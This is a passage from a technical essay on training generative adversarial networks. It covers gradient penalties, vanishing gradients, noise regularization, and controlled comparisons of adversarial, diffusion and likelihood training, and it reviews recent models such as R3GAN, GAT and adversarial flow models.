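The pair still circles, but now spirals inwards. On average, each step multiplies its distance from the center by the square root of the determinant of the two update rules. The determinant is 1 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9525, and its square root is about 0.976, so the distance shrinks by about 2.4% a step and about a tenth remains after 100 steps. (With alternating updates, it shrinks by 2.5% a step.) These numbers also come from the linearized updates.

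Too strong a penalty slows convergence. At γ = 1 the circling stops and the distance eventually shrinks by 5% a step. Beyond that, the discriminator is so flat that the generator has little slope to follow, and the rate drops to 1.3% a step at γ = 2 and 0.25% at γ = 10. The BigGAN paper also found that R1 made training more stable but images worse, although slow convergence in a linear example cannot explain the drop in image quality.

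The penalty also has to pull the slope towards zero. WGAN-GP, a popular version of the Wasserstein GAN, pulls it towards 1, so the discriminator still has a slope when the generator matches the data, and training does not converge in this example. The plain Wasserstein GAN with a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update does not converge either, because the best slope jumps between −1 and 1 whenever the generator crosses the data. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP has worked well on images but do not explain the discrepancy. Changes to the optimizer can also damp the circling, though the separate learning rates of Heusel and colleagues did not help here.

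The R1 penalty made a large difference on real images. Mescheder and colleagues trained GANs on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on celebrity faces at 1024×1024 pixels. Training quickly led to mode collapse without a penalty but was stable with R1. The advantage was much smaller on four two-dimensional datasets, where they could measure the distance to the true distribution. R1 and R2 did only slightly better there than training without a penalty when each method used its best settings.

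### When real and generated data barely overlap

The original convergence proof assumes that the discriminator is trained to its optimum before every generator step. This can't be relied on to stop the target from moving, because the discriminator may never reach an optimum. In the one-parameter GAN, for example, a discriminator trained alone against a generator at θ = 0.1 can always separate 0 from 0.1 a little better by becoming steeper. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that a similar problem arises for GANs in general.

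The argument concerns the support of a distribution, roughly the set of examples it can produce. Consider a generator that turns 100 random numbers into a 64×64 colour image. The image has 12,288 values, but the generator can vary it in only 100 directions, so its images form a surface of at most 100 dimensions in a space of 12,288. Real images also appear to lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than that space. Two such surfaces may not meet at all. If they do, they generally cross the way two curves on a sheet of paper do, at places so small that neither distribution has any probability there.

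Under these conditions, a perfect discriminator exists that assigns 1 to real images and 0 to generated ones. It is flat around almost every image, so it gives the generator no direction in which to improve. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the generator minimizes against an ideal discriminator, stays at its maximum of log 2. For example, if all the data are at the point 0, the divergence is log 2 whether the generator always outputs 1 or always outputs 0.001, and it drops to zero only when the generator always outputs exactly 0.

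A real discriminator is never perfect, but Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the problem gets worse as it improves. If ε measures how far the discriminator's values and slopes are from the perfect one's, the generator's gradient under the minimax loss is smaller than

M · ε / (1 − ε)

where M limits how strongly the generated images respond to the generator's parameters. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 0.11·M, and at ε = 0.001 it is about 0.001·M. Accurate feedback from the discriminator therefore comes with almost no gradient.

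To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, froze the generator each time, and trained a new discriminator from scratch against it. The new discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 updates, even though the images after 25 passes were good. In what they call the best case, the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator updates.

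Maximizing log D avoids the vanishing gradient, but it makes the gradient sensitive to small errors when the discriminator is nearly perfect. The gradient contains the discriminator's slope divided by its output, and on generated images both are close to zero. If both are 0.001, the ratio is 1. An error that lowers the output to 0.00001 raises the ratio to 100. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the gradient has infinite variance if the errors in the slope and the output are independent random noise. They concede that independence is too strong an assumption, but in the DCGAN experiment the log D gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, except when the GAN had already converged. Updates using these gradients made the images noticeably worse.

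The same loss may also contribute to mode collapse. When the two distributions do overlap and the discriminator is optimal, a log D step follows the gradient of

KL(p_gen ‖ p_data) − 2·JSD

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence and KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. The order of the two distributions matters. Suppose the data consist of two equally common modes and the generator produces only one of them. KL(p_gen ‖ p_data) is then log 2, about 0.69, a modest cost. Maximum likelihood minimizes KL(p_data ‖ p_gen), which is infinite in this case. The minus sign in front of the JSD is odd as well, since that term pushes the two distributions apart.

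The results on perfect discriminators apply less directly to ordinary training, where the discriminator takes about one step for each generator step and stays well short of its optimum. But they explain why researchers could not just train the discriminator harder, and why the balance between the two networks needed so much tuning. Limited data makes it easier to separate real images from generated ones almost perfectly, because the discriminator can memorize the real images, as BigGAN's nearly did on ImageNet.

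### Noise and its link to gradient penalties

Adding random noise to both real and generated examples before the discriminator receives them makes the two distributions overlap. Take the data at 0 and the generator at θ again, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each. Both are now bell curves that cover the whole line, and the raw output of the ideal discriminator is the logarithm of their ratio:

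D(x) = θ²/(2σ²) − θx/σ²

This is a straight line with slope −θ/σ². When σ = 1, the slope is −1 for a generator at 1, −0.1 for a generator at 0.1, and 0 when the generator matches the data. The ideal discriminator's slope now points towards the data from any distance and shrinks to zero as the generator gets there. But the noise must be large enough relative to the distance between the generator and the data. With σ = 0.1 and the generator at 1, the discriminator assigns the generator's position a probability of about 2 × 10^−22 of being real, and the minimax gradient is practically zero again.

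Matching the noisy distributions is not quite the same as matching the clean ones. Arjovsky and Bottou bound the distance between the clean distributions by the sum of two terms, one growing with the noise and the other with the divergence between the noisy distributions. This suggests starting with a lot of noise and gradually reducing it. They also warn that the generator's update must use noisy samples. Otherwise the discriminator can fail to penalize errors that lie exactly on the generator's thin surface, and the generator can lower its loss by producing meaningless images.

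Drawing random noise for thousands of pixel values makes the gradients more variable, and averaging out that variation takes many samples. *Stabilizing Training of Generative Adversarial Networks through Regularization* (Roth, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) therefore calculates the average effect of small noise directly, which gives a gradient penalty. Suppose the discriminator's raw output for a real image is 0, so its estimated probability that the image is real is 0.5, and the logarithm of that probability is −0.693. If noise moves the raw output to 1 or −1 with equal chance, the logarithm becomes −0.313 or −1.313. The average is −0.813, which is 0.12 lower than without noise, because the downward move lowers the logarithm more than the upward move raises it. The same input noise moves the output further when the discriminator's slope is steeper, so the noise penalizes steep slopes more.

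For small shifts, the noise adds about σ²ψ²/8 to the discriminator's loss on real data and the same on generated data. The total, σ²ψ²/4, equals the penalty (γ/2)ψ² with γ = σ²/2. In the one-parameter GAN, noise with standard deviation 1 therefore has the same linearized effect as the penalty of strength 0.5 and shrinks the distance by the same 2.4% a step.

The penalty that Roth and colleagues derived also multiplies the squared slope by a weight, (1 − D)² on real data and D² on generated data, where D here is the estimated probability that a sample is real. Both weights are 1/4 when the discriminator cannot tell real data from generated data. R1 and R2 omit these weights. The derivation holds for small noise and a discriminator near its optimum, so early in training a penalty may behave quite differently from added noise.

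*Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses noise to estimate the R1 and R2 gradient penalties. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to an image, squares the change in the discriminator's output and divides by 0.01². This avoids the compute-intensive second derivatives that an exact gradient penalty requires.

### The fixed target in diffusion

Diffusion models add noise to the data too, but they have no discriminator. For each noisy input, the data alone determine the best prediction. Suppose a dataset contains only the values 1 and −1, equally often, and training adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the noisy value is 0.5, the original was 1 with probability 0.73 and −1 with probability 0.27. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean, 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. (Predicting the noise instead is equivalent, since the noise is 0.5 minus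 the original.) The best prediction stays at 0.46 throughout training, whatever the model generates.

If the model's prediction for this input is a, its expected loss is (a − 0.46)² plus a constant. Each gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 removes 20% of the remaining error. In practice, the random draws make the steps noisy and a network's parameters affect many predictions at once, but no second network moves the target in response. Next-token prediction also has a fixed target. Lin and colleagues argue that GANs lack a fixed target in another sense, because many different mappings from random vectors to images would score equally well with the discriminator.

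When the target is fixed, a falling loss shows that the model is improving, but the loss value alone does not show how good the model is. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the lowest possible diffusion loss is usually above zero and unknown. In the example, even a perfect prediction of 0.46 leaves an average squared error of 0.79, because the noisy value does not reveal which original it came from. The lowest possible loss is close to zero when there is little noise and approaches the variance of the data when there is a lot. It depends on the dataset and the noise settings, not on the network. A loss of 0.8 could therefore come from a perfect model or from a poor one on easier data.

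Xu and colleagues estimated this minimum from the training data and subtracted it from the actual loss. They used the remaining gap to help decide which noise levels to emphasise. The new training schedules lowered FID by 2% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and by 7% to 25% on ImageNet at 64×64. Researchers couldn't calculate such a fixed minimum for a GAN generator's loss in ordinary training, because the loss changes with the discriminator.

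Even the gap does not measure image quality directly. When Xu and colleagues compared several diffusion models on CIFAR-10, the models with a smaller gap at certain intermediate noise levels had worse FIDs, though a smaller gap at somewhat lower noise levels did go with better images. A gap of zero would not be desirable either, since a model that fits a finite training set perfectly may be overfitting. Diffusion developers still have to generate images to judge their quality, but they can tell whether training is moving in the right direction without doing so.

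### What the convergence proofs assume

Mescheder and colleagues extended their result from the one-parameter example to GANs in general. They proved that training with R1 or R2 converges if the learning rate is small enough, both networks start sufficiently close to a solution, and some setting of the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly. The proof shows that adversarial training can avoid circling, but it covers only training that starts near a solution. Real generators start far away and may be unable to match the data exactly.

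Huang and colleagues note that a GAN is highly unlikely to be close to a solution early in training. R1 penalizes the discriminator's slope only on real data, so far from the solution a powerful discriminator can still become very steep on generated data. In their test, training with R1 alone diverged.

Proofs that GANs converge from any starting point need stronger assumptions than proofs of local convergence. According to *A Systematic Survey of Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2020), they require a discriminator that is always optimal and a convex-concave objective, which is bowl-shaped in the generator's direction and dome-shaped in the discriminator's. Neural networks generally meet neither condition. For local convergence, Mescheder and colleagues cite an earlier proof that GANs converge without any penalty if the data spread over the full space. But if the data lie very close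 to a thin surface, without being exactly on it, convergence may require impractically small learning rates.

None of these proofs shows that the discriminator measures the right thing. The theorem for R1 and R2 assumes that, near the solution, the discriminator can detect any departure from the data distribution. Suppose the one-parameter GAN had a second coordinate, with the data at (0, 0) and the generator at (0.1, 5), and the discriminator responded only to the first. With the penalty, the first coordinate would converge to 0 as before, but the second would stay at 5. Training would be stable, but the generator would be wrong. The same could happen with a frozen judge or any fixed loss that ignores the second coordinate, so making the target stationary would not correct the error.

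## Controlled comparisons of adversarial and non-adversarial training

To measure how much a discriminator helps or hurts in practice, which the convergence proofs do not show, researchers have to train the same network on the same data twice, once against a discriminator and once with a fixed loss. They also have to tune both versions with equal care. Dhariwal and Nichol's 2021 comparison could not isolate the discriminator's effect because the architectures also differed. Only a few studies come closer to a controlled test, and most cover narrower tasks than generating images from scratch.

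### Super-resolution with the same network

Super-resolution turns a small image into a larger, sharper one. *Does Diffusion Beat GAN in Image Super Resolution?* (Kuznedelev, Startsev and colleagues, 2024) questioned the common view that diffusion models do this better than GANs. It pointed out that the GAN in most comparisons was Real-ESRGAN, which has only 17 million parameters. The published diffusion systems it tested had between 174 million and 17.8 billion.

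The comparison used the same U-Net, a network that compresses an image in stages and then expands it again, for both a GAN and a diffusion model. The GAN's generator had 614 million parameters. The diffusion model had 631 million because it also takes in the noisy image and the step number. Both learned to enlarge pictures to four times their width and height, training on 17 million images in batches of 512.

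Kuznedelev and colleagues had human raters compare the output of successive saved copies of each model, after 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 iterations and so on, and stopped training once three comparisons in a row showed no improvement. This rule avoids stopping the slower-learning model too early, but it also gives that model more computation. The diffusion model needed up to 620,000 iterations, which took about a month on 16 A100 processors, while 140,000 iterations of GAN training took about three days on the same hardware. The diffusion model therefore used roughly ten times as much computation, although the paper describes the computational budgets as matched.

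For about the first 40,000 iterations, the GAN's generator learned only from an L1 loss, the average absolute difference between its pixels and the true ones. The team then added a discriminator and trained the generator on the sum of the L1 loss and the usual log D loss, with equal weights.

They tested both models on 244 images. In the first test, they only shrank the inputs. For the second, they retrained both models on corrupted images, then shrank the test inputs and also corrupted them to imitate poor photographs. LPIPS compares the features that a pretrained network extracts from the output and from the true image, while PSNR depends only on the squared error between the two images' pixels. In the raters' preference scores, a tie counts as half a win for each model.

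| Measure | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.208 | 0.253 |
| PSNR in decibels (higher is better) | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Raters' preference | 91% | 9% |
| LPIPS, corrupted inputs | 0.427 | 0.502 |
| PSNR, corrupted inputs | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| Raters' preference, corrupted inputs | 66% | 34% |
| Seconds per image | 0.24 | 3.20 |

On the clean inputs, the GAN's lower PSNR means about 16% more squared error, yet raters strongly preferred its images. PSNR is a poor guide to which images people prefer. When Kuznedelev and colleagues cut the diffusion model from 13 denoising steps to 6, its PSNR rose to 27.8 and its LPIPS improved to 0.229, but raters preferred the 13-step images by 48% to 19%, with the rest tied.

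The 91% probably overstates the general advantage of GANs. The raters' instructions put colour distortion first among the faults to look for, and diffusion models in this task tend to produce pale, dim images. This diffusion model was also not especially strong. Raters preferred the published diffusion system SUPIR to it, and they preferred the GAN to SUPIR by only 63% to 37%. On corrupted inputs, however, raters chose SUPIR over the GAN 70% of the time. SUPIR builds on a large pretrained image generator, which Kuznedelev and colleagues think helps when the input has lost more of its content.

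The GAN trained stably at one model size. The two networks reached a balance within several hundred iterations and improved steadily from there. Training needed no gradient penalty, though the discriminator used spectral normalization. But higher learning rates made training unstable, and in preliminary experiments the settings did not carry over to other model sizes.

### Why super-resolution is an easy case for GANs

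In super-resolution, the input determines most of the output. Enlarging an image four times in each direction replaces each pixel with a block of 16 whose average has to match the original pixel. The generator only has to fill in fine detail, such as the exact position of an edge or the texture of hair.

Suppose a pixel beside an edge is equally likely to be 0 (black) or 1 (white). If the generator outputs a, its expected L1 loss is 0.5·a + 0.5·(1 − a) = 0.5 for any a between 0 and 1. Gray therefore has the same expected loss as black or white, and a generator trained on this loss alone can produce a blurry edge. A discriminator trained on sharp edges will classify the gray pixel as fake, so the adversarial loss pushes the generator towards 0 or 1 without raising the expected L1 loss.

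The generator can always choose black here and still produce a good image. In a model that generates faces from random vectors, always making the same choice would be mode collapse. In super-resolution it isn't a problem, because the user wants one sharp image rather than a sample of all the possible ones. The L1 loss also compares each output with its own true image, so leaving out a whole kind of picture would increase the generator's loss. Kuznedelev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test tasks that need diverse outputs, where they suspect mode collapse could be a problem.

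Pretraining with the pixel loss also starts the adversarial stage close to a solution, where the convergence proofs are most relevant. Kuznedelev and colleagues call this pretraining essential because adversarial training from scratch produces artifacts. Raters still preferred the finished GAN to the version trained only with L1 loss in about 95% of cases, so the discriminator contributed a great deal. Together, these results fit the limited role described earlier, in which adversarial training is a finishing stage.

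GANs have also done well on a microscopy task, where the input again narrows down the output. Xing, Murdoch and colleagues (2024), in *Can Generative AI Replace Immunofluorescent Staining Processes?*, trained five models to take images of cells without fluorescent dyes and predict how the cells would look with them. A GAN called Pix2Pix had the lowest pixel error, and two biologists judged its details the most accurate. Palette, a diffusion model, sometimes got the number and position of the cells wrong. All five models used the same data, but their architectures differed.

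Xing and colleagues trained classifiers to identify a drug's mechanism from cell features, training and testing each one on images from the same source. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.69 to 0.71 on the diffusion models' images, 0.55 to 0.58 on the GANs' images, and 0.57 to 0.58 on real images. Because the diffusion images scored higher than real ones, they may have been easier to classify without being more faithful.

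Kopeć, Kozłowski and colleagues (2025), in *SupResDiffGAN a new approach for the Super-Resolution task*, matched the amount of training instead of training each model until it converged. They trained seven super-resolution methods on ImageNet for 330,000 steps each, with batches of 8. On a set of faces, the GAN Real-ESRGAN had the best LPIPS, 0.169, and the best diffusion model without a discriminator had 0.222. The GANs kept their original architectures, so the networks differed here too. Equal training also favors models that learn faster. Each model saw about 2.6 million examples, while the diffusion model of Kuznedelev and colleagues saw over 300 million before raters stopped noticing improvements.

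### Language GANs and maximum likelihood

Text allows a more direct comparison with likelihood training, and GANs performed worse. Researchers had hoped that GANs would fix a mismatch in next-token prediction called exposure bias. During training, a likelihood model predicts each word from real preceding words, but when it generates text, it continues from its own output, including its mistakes. A GAN's generator instead trains on its own output.

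Adversarial training is difficult for text because text consists of separate tokens. An image generator can make a pixel slightly brighter, and the discriminator's gradient shows whether that would help. A text generator outputs probabilities, say 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat", and then draws one word. Changing the probabilities to 0.61 and 0.39 usually leaves the drawn word the same, and there is no word slightly closer to "cat" than "dog" is. The discriminator's gradient therefore can't pass back through the draw to the generator.

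Most language GANs got around this with REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that needs only the discriminator's score. For each generated sentence, the update to the generator's parameters is proportional to

(r − b) · ∇ log p(sentence)

where r is the sentence's score, b is a typical score and the gradient is with respect to the generator's parameters. If b is 0.5, a sentence that scores 0.7 becomes more likely, with weight 0.2, and one that scores 0.4 becomes less likely, with weight 0.1. But a single number for a 20-word sentence does not show which words were wrong. SeqGAN, an early language GAN, estimated the value of a partial sentence by completing it several times and averaging the scores, which takes more computation and is still noisy.

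In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) built a GAN that combined improvements from several earlier papers, each of which they could switch on or off. They tried 300 combinations of settings for each dataset. Their likelihood model used the same code with adversarial training turned off, and it got only one-sixth as many trials. They also compared the likelihood model with published GANs.

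Caccia and colleagues measured each model's trade-off between quality and diversity over a range of sampling temperatures. The temperature α divides the network's raw outputs before it turns them into probabilities. If two words have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at α = 1, they have 0.94 and 0.06 at α = 0.5. A lower temperature gives safer, more repetitive text, so two models compared at a single temperature may differ only in how safe their text is.

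In a test on artificial text, a small fixed network generated the "real" sentences, so quality could be measured exactly, as the average negative log-probability that this network gives to a model's sentences (lower is better). Four published GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74. The likelihood model scored 9.40 at its normal temperature, worse than all of them on this measure, but 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4. At a temperature close to zero it scored 4.58 while repeating a single sentence. Most earlier papers had measured only quality, so the apparent advantage of adversarial training could have come from a loss of variety.

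On news text, the likelihood model had a better trade-off between quality and diversity than every GAN across the whole range. At a temperature of 0.8, 32% of its five-word sequences matched a reference collection, as measured by BLEU, and its overlap with its own other sentences was 0.41. LeakGAN, the strongest of the published REINFORCE-based GANs on this measure, matched the collection less, at 27%, and repeated itself more, at 0.51. BLEU is a weak measure of quality, and Caccia and colleagues show incoherent sentences from a model whose BLEU equals that of the training data. But they found the same ordering with scores from separately trained language models.

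Like the super-resolution GAN, their GAN began with non-adversarial training. The variety of its output dropped sharply as soon as the adversarial stage started. The best versions had a long likelihood stage and the smallest learning rate, so they stayed close to the likelihood solution. In this case, lowering the temperature could provide most of what the discriminator added.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of training a discriminator alongside the generator, because its GAN also relied on REINFORCE, which the likelihood model did not. Caccia and colleagues attribute the GAN's worse results to the combination. They also tested FM-GAN, which avoids REINFORCE, and it too performed worse than the likelihood model, so REINFORCE's noisy gradient may not fully explain the results. They left open the possibility that language GANs would eventually work, and researchers have returned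 to adversarial training of language models since 2025.

### GAN losses under equal tuning budgets

Tuning effort can decide a comparison between GANs as well. Between 2014 and 2018, researchers proposed many losses and reported better scores than the original GAN, but they had usually tuned their own losses more carefully than the baselines. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues tested seven GAN losses with nearly the same architecture on four image datasets. They tried 100 random combinations of settings for each loss on each dataset, then retrained the best combination 50 times from different random starting points.

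No loss came out ahead everywhere. On celebrity faces, WGAN-GP had an average FID of 30.0 and the original log D loss had 55.0. On handwritten digits the order reversed, with 20.3 for WGAN-GP and 6.8 for log D. On CIFAR-10 the two were close, at 55.8 and 58.5. With a large enough search, a supposedly bad loss could beat a good one that had received less tuning. Lucic and colleagues concluded that a paper should report the distribution of scores for a given budget instead of its single best result. (Their own averages leave out outlier runs, most of which were severe mode collapses or training failures.)

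These results suggest that much of the apparent progress in stabilizing GANs before 2018 came from more computation and tuning. But they apply to one small architecture, and Lucic and colleagues warn that larger networks on harder data might show bigger differences. A follow-up, *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018), found that gradient penalties can help in some cases, but that their extra setting to tune makes them less efficient when computation is limited.

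Lucic and colleagues also gave the same tuning budget to a variational autoencoder (VAE), which has no discriminator and trains on a likelihood bound. The VAE scored worse than every GAN on all four datasets, with an FID of 155.7 on CIFAR-10 against 87.1 for the worst GAN. In 2017, training without a discriminator produced much poorer images. Training on a fixed target did not beat GANs until diffusion provided a better way to use one.

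### FID's bias against diffusion models

FID may have skewed comparisons between GANs and diffusion models. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, collected images from 41 models trained on four datasets without outside data. They showed over 1,000 paid participants one image at a time and asked whether it was real or generated. They collected 207,000 responses and scored each model by the share of images that people got wrong.

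Diffusion models fooled people significantly more often than GANs did on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedroom photographs. On FFHQ, which contains portraits, the two fooled people about equally often. FID often ranked the GANs higher anyway. FID also measures the variety of the generated images, which the human test does not, but variety did not explain the disagreement. Stein and colleagues traced much of the problem to FID's reliance on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that, on portraits, responds mostly to regions outside the face. When they replaced it with DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images, the ranking agreed with people's judgments.

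The study compares finished models with different networks and amounts of training, so it cannot show that removing the discriminator caused the greater realism. Still, if a GAN and a diffusion model have the same FID on varied images, the diffusion model's images are probably more realistic. This problem with FID does not affect the super-resolution results, which rely on human raters and on comparisons with the true image.

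FID can still mislead researchers who compare newer models. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) reports an ImageNet FID of 3.85 for Improved MeanFlow, a one-step generator trained without a discriminator, and 20.14 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with 25 steps. Improved MeanFlow's images have visible distortions, while Stable Diffusion's are coherent and score higher on a model of human preferences. Part of the gap in FID arises because only Improved MeanFlow was trained on ImageNet.

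### The missing text-to-image comparison

There appears to be no matched comparison of adversarial and diffusion training for large text-to-image models, even among studies from 2025 and 2026. The benchmark of one-step models includes no GANs. Researchers know how to run closely matched comparisons, but these recent ones compare diffusion with next-token prediction and also leave out GANs. *Know, then Draw* (2026) compares image generators of about 400 million parameters trained on the same images in the same order. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares language models across a range of dataset sizes and computing budgets, and finds that diffusion models keep benefiting from repeated data for up to about 100 passes, compared with about 4 for next-token models.

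Differences in architecture would make a fair comparison hard to design. Many recent image generators use transformers, but Lin and colleagues report that ordinary GAN training "simply diverges" on a standard transformer. If both methods had to use that network, the GAN would fail at the start, and if each used the network that suited it best, the architectures would differ. Researchers would have to run both comparisons, and count the failed runs in each, to learn how much of the difference in results comes from the discriminator.

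## GANs trained from scratch since the shift

Several teams have returned to GANs since diffusion took over image generation. Some trained a generator from random starting parameters, with a discriminator as its main or only source of information about real images. Their results are the most direct evidence on whether adversarial training now works as a standalone method.

Two text-to-image GANs, GigaGAN and StyleGAN-T, appeared in 2023. Both kept the basic network of the StyleGAN series, which Huang and colleagues point out still resembles the DCGAN of 2015. On ImageNet at 256×256, GigaGAN reached an FID of 3.45, about half of BigGAN-deep's 6.95, with help from a frozen network already trained to extract image features. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) do not count such models as evidence that GANs scale, because each was a single large model tuned extensively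 for its own task.

### The relativistic loss in R3GAN

Huang and colleagues released R3GAN in January 2025. They changed the loss first and then modernized the network. An ordinary discriminator scores each image on its own, whereas the relativistic loss compares each generated image with a real one. If D is the discriminator's raw output, x a real image and G(z) a generated one, the two networks minimize

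generator: log(1 + e^(D(x) − D(G(z))))

discriminator: log(1 + e^(D(G(z)) − D(x)))

If the discriminator gives the real image a score of 2 and the generated one −1, the generator's loss is 3.05 and the discriminator's is 0.05. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither loss, because the losses depend only on the difference between the scores.

The relativistic loss penalizes mode dropping because it compares each generated image with a real one. Suppose the data have two equally common modes, A and B, and the generator produces only A. The discriminator outputs 0 for images in A, where it cannot distinguish real from generated, and 5 for images in B, which are all real. With the log D loss, each generated image has a loss of log(1 + e^0) = 0.69, whatever the discriminator outputs for B. With the relativistic loss, the value is 0.69 when the paired real image is from A and 5.01 when it is from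 B, an average of 2.85. The missing mode therefore raises the relativistic loss, but the generator still has to reach B by following the discriminator's gradient.

Huang and colleagues cite a proof that the classic loss has exponentially many bad local minima, where training can get stuck with modes missing, and that the relativistic loss has none. Even without bad local minima, gradient descent may not reach the solution. Huang and colleagues proved that training with the relativistic loss alone does not always converge, for example when the data lie almost at a single point. Adding R1 or R2, which penalize the discriminator's slope, makes training converge if it starts near a solution.

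### R3GAN on digits, faces and ImageNet

The 1,000-mode test uses Stacked MNIST, in which each image combines three handwritten digits and each combination is a mode. The KL divergence in the table measures how far the frequencies of the generated combinations are from uniform, so lower is better.

| Loss | Penalties | Modes covered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | R1 | Training diverged | – |
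| Relativistic | R1 | Training diverged | – |
| Classic | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |

Every run used the same small network, so the table shows the effect of each remedy separately. R2 stopped training from diverging, which no strength of R1 from 0.1 to 100 had done with the relativistic loss. The relativistic loss then recovered the missing modes and made the mode frequencies more even. If the classic GAN had produced its 693 modes equally often, its divergence would have been only about 0.37, so it must have produced some modes far more often than others.

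Many earlier GANs fail this test. StyleGAN2 covers 940 of the 1,000 modes, and the original DCGAN covers only 99. With its final network, R3GAN covered all 1,000 and reduced the divergence to 0.029. However, digits are easy images to generate, and counting digit combinations with a classifier doesn't measure the variety within each one.

Huang and colleagues turned StyleGAN2 into R3GAN in stages on FFHQ, a portrait dataset, keeping the parameter count roughly constant and training each version on 5 million images. StyleGAN2 had an FID of 7.52, which rose to 12.46 without its many special features, such as noise injection and a mechanism that encourages variety within a batch. The new loss lowered the FID to 11.65, and changes to the network lowered it to 7.05, so most of the improvement on faces came from the network. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made it possible to modernize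 the network. This is plausible, but the stripped-down StyleGAN2 had also trained stably on faces with R1 alone. Whether R1 is enough seems to depend on the data.

After longer training with tuned settings, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on FFHQ at 256×256 pixels, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. It also scored better on these portraits than several diffusion models, including a latent diffusion model that scored 4.98 with 200 passes per image. The comparison with diffusion models deserves less weight, because FID tends to favour GANs over diffusion models that people find equally realistic.

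On ImageNet at 64×64, a harder test of variety, R3GAN had an FID of 2.09, against 4.06 for BigGAN-deep and 2.07 for Dhariwal and Nichol's best diffusion model. Its recall was 0.59, compared with 0.48 for BigGAN-deep and roughly 0.63 for many diffusion models. So the coverage gap that researchers gave as a reason for leaving GANs had become small at this resolution. Huang and colleagues did not test larger ImageNet images or text prompts.

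R3GAN is also unusually clear evidence about adversarial training, because its generator learns from the adversarial loss alone and its discriminator starts without pretrained features. StyleGAN-XL had reached an FID of 2.19 on the portraits with a discriminator built on an ImageNet classifier. FID also relies on an ImageNet classifier, and earlier work had found that discriminators built this way lower FID without making images look better to human judges.

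### Transformer GANs and the frozen feature network

Hyun and colleagues combined R3GAN's loss and both penalties with transformers, the networks behind most large generative models. Their GAN, called GAT, generates compressed images rather than pixels. A frozen variational autoencoder (VAE), trained earlier by another team, compresses each 256×256 ImageNet image to a 32×32 grid with four numbers per cell. GAT learns to produce such grids, and the VAE turns them back into images.

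Hyun and colleagues found two problems when they enlarged the networks. The first was that the early layers of the generator did almost nothing, and removing one barely changed the image. They therefore made the generator output intermediate images at several depths. The training program adds heavy noise to the earliest image, less to later ones and none to the last, and gives them all to the discriminator together with equally noisy copies of a real image. The early layers then have to get the coarse structure right, because only that survives the heavy noise.

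The second problem was divergence. Diffusion transformers can use the same learning rate at every size, but GAT could not. In a wider network, more numbers feed into each output, so one training step at the same learning rate changes the output more. Hyun and colleagues scaled the rate inversely with width:

rate = base rate × (base width / new width)

The learning rate is halved each time the model's width doubles. The second-smallest model diverged when trained with the smallest model's rate. With the rule, all four sizes trained without further tuning, and larger models scored better. A curve fitted to the results implies that ten times as much training computation divides FID by about 2.9. Success at all four sizes is better evidence of reliability than a single good score, because BigGAN's training became less stable as Brock and colleagues enlarged the model.

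GAT also uses DINOv2, a frozen feature network trained on images without labels. During training, the discriminator has to make its own features for real images similar to DINOv2's, in addition to telling real images from generated ones. FID was consistently worse without this extra task. DINOv2 influences the generator only through the discriminator. Improving the discriminator seems to matter a lot, since enlarging it alone lowered FID more than enlarging the generator alone.

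The largest GAT reached an FID of 2.18 after 60 epochs, or passes through ImageNet. Its recall was 0.57, compared with 0.53 for MeanFlow (a one-step generator trained without a discriminator) and 0.28 for BigGAN-deep in the 2021 comparison. GAT also scored better than MeanFlow on a second distance, 1.86 against 3.17, which uses features from CLIP, so its lead does not depend on the network used for FID.

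### Adversarial flow models and the choice of map

Lin and colleagues wanted adversarial training to work on an unmodified transformer. They attribute much of the instability to the fact that adversarial training doesn't specify which image the generator should produce from each random vector.

Suppose the data are split equally between −1 and 1, and the random input z comes from a bell curve centred on 0. The generator could send negative inputs to −1 and positive ones to 1, or do the reverse. It could also cut the line into many intervals and send them alternately to −1 and 1. Infinitely many such maps match the data exactly, and Lin and colleagues argue that the generator keeps drifting between these maps during training.

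Their remedy gives the generator a second loss term, a transport penalty:

λ · (1/n) · E[‖G(z) − z‖²]

n is the number of values in an image, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the input z must have as many values as the image. The penalty is small when the output stays close to the input. In the example, sending negative inputs to −1 and positive ones to 1 gives an average squared distance of 0.40, while the reverse gives 3.60. A theorem from optimal transport shows that only one map minimizes the average squared distance when the input is Gaussian. In a one-dimensional test, ordinary GANs learned different maps from different starting parameters, while GANs with the penalty learned the same map every time.

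The penalty also pushes the generator towards copying its input, so the penalty's strength, λ, has to fall during training. After 100 epochs, a small model had an FID of 29.4 with λ held at 0.2, and 8.51 when λ fell gradually to 0.01.

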